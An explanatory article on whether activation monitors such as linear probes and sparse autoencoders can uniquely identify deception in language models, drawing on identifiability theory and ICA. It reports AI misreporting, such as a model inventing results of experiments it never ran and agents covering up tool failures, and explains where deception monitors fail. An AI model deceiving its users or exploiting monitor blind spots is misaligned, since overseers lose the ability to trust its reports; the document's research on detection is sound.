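# Whether monitors can uniquely recover deception-related features from a model's activations

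## What monitors read and what unique recovery means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer, and whoever runs the model can record them. An activation monitor is a second, much smaller program that takes these activations and returns a warning score, for example for misuse by the user or deception by the model. Such monitors are appealing for detecting deception because a model that misleads its user will not usually say so in its text, but its activations may still differ between honest and misleading answers.

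A monitor that scores well on its test examples may have found deception, or something that only accompanied deception in those examples. Statisticians study this kind of problem as a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely or up to a stated ambiguity. Much of the relevant theory grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording, into their sources.

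### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token position and add to it at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at a given layer as the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers so far have added. An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position, and it typically has thousands of entries. A single entry need not mean anything, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the whole space. A feature is a direction (or a more complicated shape) that corresponds to a concept.

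A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The simplest kind is linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard recipe. They run labelled texts through the model, collect the activations x at one middle layer, and fit a vector w and a number b so that

score = σ(average over tokens of w·x + b)

comes close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the others. Here w·x is the ordinary dot product, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In use, the monitor raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Geometrically the probe measures how far the activations lie along one direction, w. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model has computed the activations anyway.

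Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale doesn't change it.

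Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns x into a code z, a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz plus a constant, where the columns of D are the atoms. In the version that Barez and colleagues treat as canonical, training minimises

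‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes large codes, with λ setting the balance. Developers usually hold the atoms at length one, since otherwise the network could cheat by shrinking z and lengthening the atoms to match. Nothing in this objective mentions honesty, or any other concept. The names come afterwards, when a person or another language model looks at the texts on which an atom is most active and guesses what they have in common.

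Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one, and they apply the same caveat to all such findings.

### What laboratories use monitors for

Developers already run probes on live traffic, mostly to catch misuse by users. Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and that the error fell further when the system sent the uncertain 8% of cases to a prompted language model. They also found that probes trained on short inputs generalised badly to long ones.

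Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe on internal activations screens all of Fable's traffic and escalates whatever looks cyber-related to a separate language-model classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a related defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that combines the scores of linear probes and external classifiers.

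Misuse is comparatively easy to label because a person or a model can usually tell from the conversation whether a user has asked for help with a break-in. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from a language-model judge, and leaves open how well probes work against models that deliberately try to evade them.

Laboratories do look for something closer to deception when they test a model before release. For the same system card, Anthropic used a tool that translates single activations into English, and searched transcripts for places where the translation differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 reported that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The translated activations described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the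 experiment". The transcript alone showed that the report was false. The activations add evidence for a further claim, that the model represented the report as false while writing it. This evidence is only as reliable as the link between the activations and the hidden variable they supposedly represent.

### When data fix an answer

The theory starts from a simple picture. Some latent variables, unobserved quantities s = (s₁, s₂, …), helped to produce each activation. Let s₁ be the model's intent to mislead and s₂ the degree to which the conversation is fiction. An unknown mixing function f turns them into the observation:

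x = f(s)

The function f may be a composition of several steps, such as from the situation to the text and from the text to the activation x. The developer can collect x for as many conversations as the budget allows, but cannot observe s or f.

Write θ for everything unknown, that is, the mixing function together with the distribution of the latent variables. Each choice of θ implies some distribution P_θ for the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if

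P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Two parameter settings that give the same data distribution must, in other words, be the same setting.

Their example is a coin. If θ is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable because the share of heads approaches θ over many tosses. A computer simulation of the coin might instead draw a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and print "heads" if z is above zero. The probability of heads is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is about 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 5 and σ = 10. A billion tosses would therefore give a very precise estimate of μ/σ but could not determine μ.

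All the pairs with the same ratio form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. Researchers often settle for identifying the class rather than a single member of it, and call the quantity identifiable up to that class. Whether this is enough depends on the use. The ratio is all someone needs to bet on the coin, but it doesn't determine μ.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model, not of the estimation method. More tosses reduce sampling error and a better algorithm finds a best-fitting pair faster, but neither reduces the number of best-fitting pairs. A further assumption would help. Assuming that σ = 1 makes μ identifiable, although if σ was really 2, the estimate of μ will converge to the wrong number. A new kind of observation, such as a printout of z, would also help. Joshi, Mueller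 and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this second remedy with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be distinguished with a magnet but not by looking or weighing.

### Remixes, and three kinds of recovery

For a network that learns features from activations, the counterpart of the pair (μ, σ) is the choice of coordinates. An autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q is trained to make q(r(x)) close to x. Joshi and colleagues note that one can insert any invertible map a between the two, so that the encoder becomes a⁻¹∘r and the decoder becomes q∘a. The insertions cancel, so the reconstruction error stays the same, but the features change. The result is a remix, meaning a recovered feature that blends several latent variables yet fits the data as well as the unblended ones.

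Suppose the original encoder happened to return (s₁, s₂), intent and fiction. An equally good one returns

(s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂).

A plain lie outside fiction, with s = (1, 0), now has the features (1, 1), and an honestly told story, with s = (0, 1), has the features (1, −1). A monitor that reads only the first feature gives both the same score. The reconstruction loss does not penalize this version. Extra assumptions about s can shrink the set of candidates, but independence of the latent variables is not enough on its own for unique recovery when f can be any nonlinear function.

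Identifiability theorems differ in how much remixing they rule out. The strongest of the usual guarantees is elementwise recovery, in which each latent variable comes out separately, up to order and a rescaling or one-variable transformation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write it as

ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(s_π(j))

where π shuffles the order and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. In the running example the network might return (s₂³, −2s₁). The leftover ambiguity is mild. A continuous invertible function of one number either always rises or always falls, so the second output ranks conversations by intent to mislead, only upside down, and a few labelled cases would reveal which output to use and which way up to read it.

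Blockwise recovery separates a group of latent variables from the others without splitting the group. If intent and fiction form one block, the network might return

(s₁ + s₂³, s₁ + s₂³ + s₂).

The conversation's language and topic cannot affect these two outputs, but each output mixes intent with fiction, and the mixture can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Intent can still be recovered from the outputs. For example, if the outputs are u₁ and u₂, intent might be s₁ = u₁ − (u₂ − u₁)³, but a linear probe cannot compute the cubic term.

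With affine recovery all the latent variables come out together, up to an unknown linear map and shift:

ẑ = Ms + c, with M an invertible matrix.

An example is (2s₁ + s₂ + 3, s₁ − s₂). Neither output is intent alone, but adding the two, subtracting 3 and dividing by 3 gives s₁ exactly. A linear probe with suitable labels can learn this step. Affine recovery is therefore much more useful to someone who has labels for the right variable than to someone who inspects the outputs one at a time and tries to name them. It is neither stronger nor weaker than blockwise recovery, since it lets every variable mix with every other, but only linearly. Which guarantee a monitor needs depends on its job.

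### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

"Unique" can mean two things here, and interpretability research has often run them together. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, pull them apart. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs arrive at the same representation. More exactly, for any two optimal solutions r and r′ there is a map h from some simple class, such as rotations or linear maps, with

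‖r(x) − h(r′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input, where ε is a tolerance for small distortions. Structural identifiability replaces the second run with the true latent variables:

‖h(r(x)) − s‖ ≤ ε.

Anyone with enough computing power can test the first property, as Nelson and colleagues did with two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They aligned the two copies' representations as closely as they could and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The error was 0.219 when they only reordered the coordinates, 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. They count this as excellent linear alignment, as theory predicts for such models. The agreement is not exact, and the drop from 0.219 to 0.131 suggests that the two copies mostly share the space as a whole rather than its individual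 coordinates.

Agreement between runs is necessary for correctness. If two runs both match the true variables up to simple maps, so that h(r(x)) = s = h′(r′(x)), then applying h′ and undoing h turns the second representation into the first, so the runs match each other. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call run-to-run agreement a "pre-requisite" for recovering any ground truth, and ordinary SAEs often fail to meet it.

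The reverse does not hold, because every run can produce the same remix. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment never changes without topic changing too, the method has a well-defined answer that is neither sentiment nor topic. Similarly, if every lie in a deception monitor's training data occurs in role-play, ten runs with different random seeds might all settle on s₁ + s₂, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

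Nelson, Fumero and colleagues had to add assumptions about how the data are generated to get from agreement between runs to correctness. Their theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that the mixing function nearly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Comparing runs cannot establish the first two assumptions, and independence looks doubtful for intent to mislead, which presumably varies with the topic and the stakes. Researchers also cannot simply check the result, because evaluating structural identifiability requires the true variables. They have these for images rendered by computer from known settings, but nobody has a record of them for deception, and it is not obvious what such a record would contain.

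## Which variable counts as intent to mislead

Researchers can't record the true value of a variable until they specify which variable they mean. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the target of every interpretability claim and say which alternatives the evidence leaves open. They add that an identifiability result describes what researchers can recover and doesn't settle what exists. For deception, at least five quantities could be the target, and there is a dispute about whether the most important one is inside the model at all.

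### Five candidates

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent whether last night's backup worked. The backup failed, and the agent has read this in a log. The agent's operator has told it to play Sam, a cheerful technician who hides failures from customers. The agent answers "Yes, it worked" so that the manager will believe this and stop asking. All five candidates are present here, but with small changes to the story, some would be present without the others.

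| Candidate | A version in which only this one is present |
|---|---|
| The statement is false | The log wrongly records a success. The agent trusts it and answers "Yes, it worked." |
| The statement contradicts what the model represents as true | The backup worked, but the log wrongly records a failure. The model gives "No" the higher probability, the random draw that picks each word lands on "Yes", and the answer happens to be true. |
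| The model was told to deceive | The backup failed and the operator wants failures hidden. The agent disobeys and answers "No, it failed." |
| A character in the text is deceiving | The manager pastes in a short story and asks what happens. The agent correctly answers that a technician lies about a backup. |
| The model produces the statement in order to cause a false belief | The backup started at two and then failed. On its own initiative the agent answers "It started at two, right on schedule", so that the manager will assume it finished. |

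Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, observed the unlucky draw in the second row. Shkolnikov gave two open models a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it, and measured which answer each model favoured before sampling an answer. Sampling sometimes returned the false answer even when the model favoured the true one.

If a developer trains a probe to distinguish the original story from plain honest answers, all five labels agree on every example, so the developer can't tell from the fit which label the probe has learned.

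One option is to give up on detecting intent and detect the second candidate, known falsehood, instead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss this option and grant that known falsehoods are much easier to elicit than strategic deception. But a known-falsehood detector can miss the agent that says "right on schedule". Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that a deceptive game character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. Someone who thinks to ask follow-up questions might force such a speaker into an outright falsehood.

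The second candidate also requires knowing what the model believes at that moment, which a prompt can change. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. Gemini behaved differently on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. One of these prompts casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini wrote stage directions for its character, and on MASK prompts it almost always dropped the role when told it could stop role-playing.

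### A causal definition

The fifth candidate is the one that the word "deception" usually suggests, and it needs a definition of intent. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
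2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief here is a matter of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Intention rests on a test with guarantees. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate it with Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer bother, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. In symbols, let π be the policy the agent chose, π̂ some alternative and U the agent's utility. The agent intended the outcomes O if, for some π̂,

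E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. (O may also be part of a larger minimal set, for agents with several reasons.) The minimality condition removes side effects. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, intended the payout but not the damage to the car.

In a small game from Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and knows its type. It earns 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its opponent sees only the action and attacks whoever retreats. Always defending averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, while the honest policy of retreating when weak averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the signaller always defends. If the opponent were certain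 to hold back, honesty would earn 3. That is at least as much as the 2.9 from always defending, so the signaller intended the opponent to hold back. The third condition also holds, because the signaller's action doesn't depend on its type and so, by the behavioural test, it doesn't believe that it is strong. A weak signaller therefore deceives the opponent about its strength.

The definition handles most of the backup stories well. Suppose the agent says "Oh sure, it worked perfectly, like every night this week", and the manager catches the tone. The manager forms no false belief, so the second condition fails. If the manager misses the tone and does nothing, the first condition fails instead, provided the agent wanted the manager to check. An honest mistake fails the third condition, because the agent believes what it says. The misleading truth satisfies all three conditions. The agent never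 says φ, which here is "the backup finished", but the definition doesn't require it to.

The definition is harder to apply to role-play because someone has to decide who S and T are. If T is a user who asked for a scene about a lying technician, T believes nothing false. If T is the customer inside the scene, there is deception, but S is Sam. The definition gives a clear answer once S and T are chosen, but it doesn't specify how to choose them. It is also slightly wider than the fifth candidate because it requires only that S intended T's decision. A speaker who wanted the decision but was indifferent to the false belief behind it can still count as a deceiver.

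Applied to a real model, the test again leaves several explanations for the same data. Ward and colleagues prove that intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by the agent's own beliefs and goals, if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. GPT-4 meets these conditions at best roughly. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". On a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since its behaviour changed when that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have changed the model's beliefs, by telling it what the text was about, or its goals, by shifting the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

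### Sarcasm, peasants and recited lines

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on cases that separate falsehood from intent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained the probes in 2025 on activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. One probe's training prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive and gave it the beginning of a fact to complete. The other probe's training data came from dialogues in which the model played characters with a reason to lie.

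The new test sets resembled this material but involved no deceit. In some, the model completed facts sarcastically, played "wrong answers only", or spoke as an alien newly arrived on Earth or a fourteenth-century farmer. In others, it received a deceptive line from the role-play data and had to recite it as an actor, paraphrase it or translate it into Spanish. Gupta and colleagues labelled every response honest, so each alarm counted as a false positive. They scored each token of the response and averaged the scores.

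Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the responses in the sarcasm, wrong-answers-only, counterfactual and recital sets, but on less than 36% in the alien, paraphrase and translation sets. In the medieval farmer set, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the statements and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play framing, false content or the general topic of deception, and not to intent. The sarcasm result is good evidence that the probes don't respond to intent, because a sarcastic speaker says something false without trying to fool anyone. But whether the alarms are errors depends on what the monitor is meant to detect, since flagging sarcasm is arguably correct if the target is known falsehoods.

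It is less clear what the probes do measure. They can't be responding only to false content, since recited and translated lines contain the same sort of invented excuse but got very different scores. The translations and paraphrases in the published examples include remarks to the user about the wording, which may have diluted the average. The low rate for the alien is also only weak evidence that the probes don't flag innocent falsehoods, because the alien in the published example correctly says that Russia is the largest country. The farmer provides better evidence. Two probes with the same name and underlying model classified the same farmer sentences in opposite ways, so they did not measure the same thing, at least at the alarm thresholds used.

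The tests contain no real lies, so they can't show whether a lie would have scored even higher. A different threshold would also change every rate. The instruction probe was trained on unfinished facts but tested on whole responses. Gupta and colleagues limit the finding to these probes under these conditions.

### Whether there is a fact to recover

A better-designed probe would help only if the model contains a variable for intent to mislead. On one view it does, because some quantity inside the network tracks whether the model is going to mislead, and later steps of the computation use that quantity.

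*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on the open model Qwen3-14B on tasks with broken tools or missing files. It sorted the runs by whether the agent reported the problem or covered it up, for example by inventing results. A detector that read only activations from before the decisive step told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.894, and did as well (0.904) when the seven steps just before the decisive one were also left out. Adding the average difference between honest and deceptive runs to the activations turned 56% of selected deceptive runs honest. So something in the activations precedes the deception and influences it, but it need not be intent to mislead. A tendency to guess when a tool fails would also show up early and lead to invented results, and the average difference contains everything that distinguishes the two groups.

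In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tried to hold everything except intent constant. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a tenth of all moves were reversed at random, so an agent could break a promise to cooperate on purpose or by accident. For agents with a deceptive persona, a probe separated the two cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for a classifier given only facts from the prompt. But only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, and the probe used activations from the token where the model declares its move, so it may simply have detected the move.

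Shkolnikov's main experiment comes closer to the fifth candidate, because it varied whether a false answer could mislead anybody. A model playing a trading agent had used inside information, and its manager either knew this or didn't. Gemma 4's preference for denial was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager didn't know, and Qwen 3.6's was 13 points stronger. Under negatively framed questions, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. Shkolnikov takes this as evidence that the recipient's knowledge affects the model's preference, but not that the model has a deceptive goal of its own. The prompt or the training data could have supplied the goal.

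On the other view, intent is an observer's description of behaviour. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief or goal predicts what it does. An internal representation might be enough for the belief, but it isn't necessary. A chess program may regularly play discovered attacks (moves that unmask an attack by another piece) although nothing in its code represents them, because its search finds each one separately.

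Another of Shkolnikov's experiments shows that a model can confidently report a choice it never made. He told the models to choose one of ten options in secret and to reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could have held a choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers spread over all ten. When the prompt had specified the secret option, they named it about 99.9% of the time. A probe could have found a secret choice only when the prompt had specified one.

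If intent is a variable in the computation, x = f(s) applies literally, and intent is one of the entries of s. The statement "this probe has recovered intent" is then true or false whether or not anyone can check it, and two probes that rank the same cases differently can't both be right. The statement could still be false because no single entry of s represents intent. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to run on separate mechanisms, in which case a monitor would need to recover several variables.

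If intent is a description of a model's behaviour, any uniqueness claim has to be weaker. Several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the behaviour equally well, and if no further fact decides between them, no amount of activation data will either. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom. A developer could still hope to show that all the equally good descriptions agree on the cases the monitor has to judge. That standard is demanding, but researchers can test it through behaviour, for instance by checking whether the model still hides the failed backup from a manager who has already seen the log.

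## Why independence alone cannot recover a hidden variable

Suppose that intent to mislead is a variable inside the model, one entry of s in x = f(s), and that a developer has unlimited activations but no labels. The developer then needs some other assumption to identify the variable. ICA assumes that the latent variables are independent, so it looks for coordinates of the data that carry no information about one another and uses these as estimates of the latent variables. This usually works if f is linear, but fails if f can be any smooth invertible function.

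### Linear mixtures

Linear ICA assumes x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of s, called sources, are independent. If at most one source is Gaussian (normally distributed), the distribution of x determines the sources up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this theorem to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. The scale cannot be determined because doubling a source and halving the matching column of A leaves x unchanged.

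Much of A is easy to find by whitening x, a linear rescaling that makes its coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance one. This leaves only a rotation unknown, possibly with a reflection. For two sources, the rotation is a single angle θ.

With Gaussian sources, the data contain no information about θ. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation leaves it unchanged.

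Two independent uniform variables fill a square instead. Rotated by 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner, and its coordinates are no longer independent. When the first is at its maximum, for example, the second has to be zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that this happens for non-Gaussian sources in general, and for two sources it takes only a few lines. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the sources, and let y₁ and y₂ be the coordinates after a rotation by θ. The log density of y is

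log p₁(cos θ·y₁ + sin θ·y₂) + log p₂(−sin θ·y₁ + cos θ·y₂).

If y₁ and y₂ are independent as well, this must equal a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating once by each variable then gives zero:

sin θ cos θ · [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

One way to satisfy the equation is sin θ cos θ = 0. The rotation is then a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, both second derivatives must then equal the same constant, so both log densities are quadratic and both sources are Gaussian. A single non-Gaussian source is therefore enough to fix the angle. (This proof needs smooth densities, but the classical theorem also covers the uniform case.)

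Algorithms use the same asymmetry through the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the individual variables are. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable and −0.6 for an equally weighted sum of two independent, identically distributed uniform variables. An algorithm can therefore rotate the axes until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.

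### Darmois's construction

The French statistician Georges Darmois also found why nothing similar works for nonlinear mixtures. For example, height and weight are dependent, since tall people tend to weigh more. Suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, because in every height group a tenth of the people are in the lowest tenth. No information is lost, since height and percentile together determine weight. Height and percentile are thus independent components of the data, but the underlying causes may be other variables, such as genes and diet.

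The general proof starts from a standard fact. If X is a continuous random variable with cumulative distribution function F, then F(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, because

P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u.

For two observed coordinates, define

z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

By the standard fact, for every value of x₁, z₂ is uniform among the data points with that value. So z₂ is independent of x₁, and therefore of z₁. z₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and z₂ together determine x₂. This makes x an invertible function of two independent variables, which is all that nonlinear ICA requires of a solution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the same construction for more coordinates as a recursion that conditions each coordinate on all the earlier ones.

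But z₁ is only a rescaled copy of x₁, an arbitrary observed coordinate. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome "absurd", since any observed variable could count as a source if independence were the only test. The developer could also change coordinates first, so that x₁ and the resulting "source" are both a blend of intent, topic and language. Requiring non-Gaussian outputs doesn't help, because transforming each output separately can give it any continuous distribution. Gresele and colleagues add that the outputs are independent even if the true sources were not. A developer therefore can't tell from finding independent coordinates whether the latent variables are independent.

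Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the counterexample in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998). They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted, and how to construct families of them. Their longer 1999 journal article contains a second construction besides Darmois's, as Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf explain in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022). It uses an invertible map m that mixes the latent variables but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Then s′ = m⁻¹(s) has the same distribution as s, and x = f(m(s′)), so s′ with the mixing function f∘m explains the data exactly as well as s with f.

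Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in Theorem 1 of *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many maps m preserve the distribution while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. So even a developer who knew the exact distribution of the true latent variables could not tell them from a version in which each variable is a blend of all of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard both results as slight extensions of Darmois's. The 2019 theorem was still useful, because many researchers were then trying to make neural networks "disentangle" images into separate factors by rewarding independence.

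### Intent and role-play, rotated by 45 degrees

Let s₁ be intent to mislead and s₂ the degree of role-play, and suppose that both are independent standard normal variables, with zero as the average. Suppose the developer observes

x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁.

The second coordinate is intent itself, so this ought to be an easy case. Applying Darmois's construction to x₂ first and then to x₁, and converting the uniform outputs back to normal ones, returns (s₁, s₂), the right answer. In the opposite order the first output is x₁ rescaled to variance one, (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Given x₁, the variable x₂ is normal with mean x₁/2 and variance 1/2, so the second output is

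(x₂ − x₁/2)·√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These are the original variables rotated by 45 degrees (with a reflection). They are also independent standard normal variables, and together they reproduce x exactly. The developer has no statistical reason to prefer either order.

A monitor that used r = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 as its measure of intent would often be wrong about whether a conversation is above or below average in intent. The point (s₁, s₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs of r and s₁ differ when the point lies in one of the two opposite 45-degree wedges between the lines s₁ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ = 0. These wedges cover 90 of the 360 degrees, so the signs agree only 75% of the time. For a rotation by any angle θ up to 90 degrees, the agreement is 1 − θ/180°. It falls to 50% at 90 degrees, where the supposed intent variable is actually role-play. All these angles fit the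 data equally well. Agreement is lower when more variables are blended equally, at about 60% for ten variables and 53% for a hundred.

For linear mixtures, non-Gaussian sources solved the problem. To see why they don't here, let intent and role-play be independent uniform variables u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, which can be read as percentiles. A plain rotation would now be detectable, as with the square on its corner. But the developer can convert both variables to normal ones, rotate those and convert back:

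v₁ = Φ((Φ⁻¹(u₁) + Φ⁻¹(u₂))/√2)
v₂ = Φ((Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(u₂))/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both v₁ and v₂ are uniform and they are independent, so they fill the same square as u₁ and u₂. Locatello and colleagues use this three-step map for their proof. Three invented conversations show what it does.

| Conversation | Intent u₁ | Role-play u₂ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
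| A plain lie | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| A slight evasion | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| An honestly told story | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

On v₁ the honest story ranks above the lie, and the evasion drops from the upper half to the lower half. Since Φ is increasing and Φ(0) = 1/2, v₁ is above 1/2 exactly when the rotated normal variable is positive. So v₁ and u₁ fall in the same half of the scale 75% of the time, as before.

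### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results assume unrestricted smooth mixing, independent samples and no side information. Recovery may be possible if any of these assumptions changes. If the samples come from a time series or from several known contexts, the recovered sources must satisfy many more independence conditions, and sources built by Darmois's construction generally violate some of them. Sparsity and interventions can also add constraints.

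The other option is to add an assumption about the mixing function, but the results depend heavily on the type of function. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if the function is a conformal map, which preserves angles locally, the sources can be recovered up to order, sign, shift and a common scale, under mild conditions on the sources. They also prove that recovery fails for maps that preserve volume.

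Gresele and colleagues propose a condition between these two. They require that each source move the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the other sources, at every point. They motivate this with a party at which several people talk at once. The speakers' positions affect what the microphones record, and nobody has adjusted one speaker's position to fit another's. Solutions from Darmois's construction violate the condition whenever the observed coordinates are dependent. So does the three-step remix, if the true mixing is conformal and the rotation blends a non-Gaussian source with others. In simulations with five or seven sources, penalizing violations brought the learned sources closer to the true ones, while most models fitted the data well with or without the penalty. This is good evidence that a model can fit the data perfectly and still recover the wrong sources,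 and that the right extra assumption can help. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully proved identifiability. For deception, the condition would mean that intent and role-play always move the activations in perpendicular directions. Checking that seems to require knowing both variables already.

The theorems show that wrong solutions exist, but not how likely a trained network is to arrive at one.

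### The reply from inductive bias

Researchers who are more hopeful about unlabelled data rely on this last limit. Networks, training methods and real data all have inductive biases, which are tendencies that favour some solutions over others. The three-step remix looks contrived, and a network biased towards simple functions might never learn it. Locatello and colleagues accept that biases can suffice in practice, but add that the bias must suit the data as well as the network, because it could otherwise favour a solution that isn't the true one.

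The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks. With Gaussian latent variables, the remix is just a rotation of the truth and hardly more complicated. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many deep generative models assume Gaussian latent variables, which brings back the rotation problem. In the non-Gaussian case, mapping the remix back to the truth takes the same three steps as mapping the truth to the remix, with the rotation reversed. To choose by simplicity, the developer would have to know whether f is simpler than f∘m, but the developer knows neither function.

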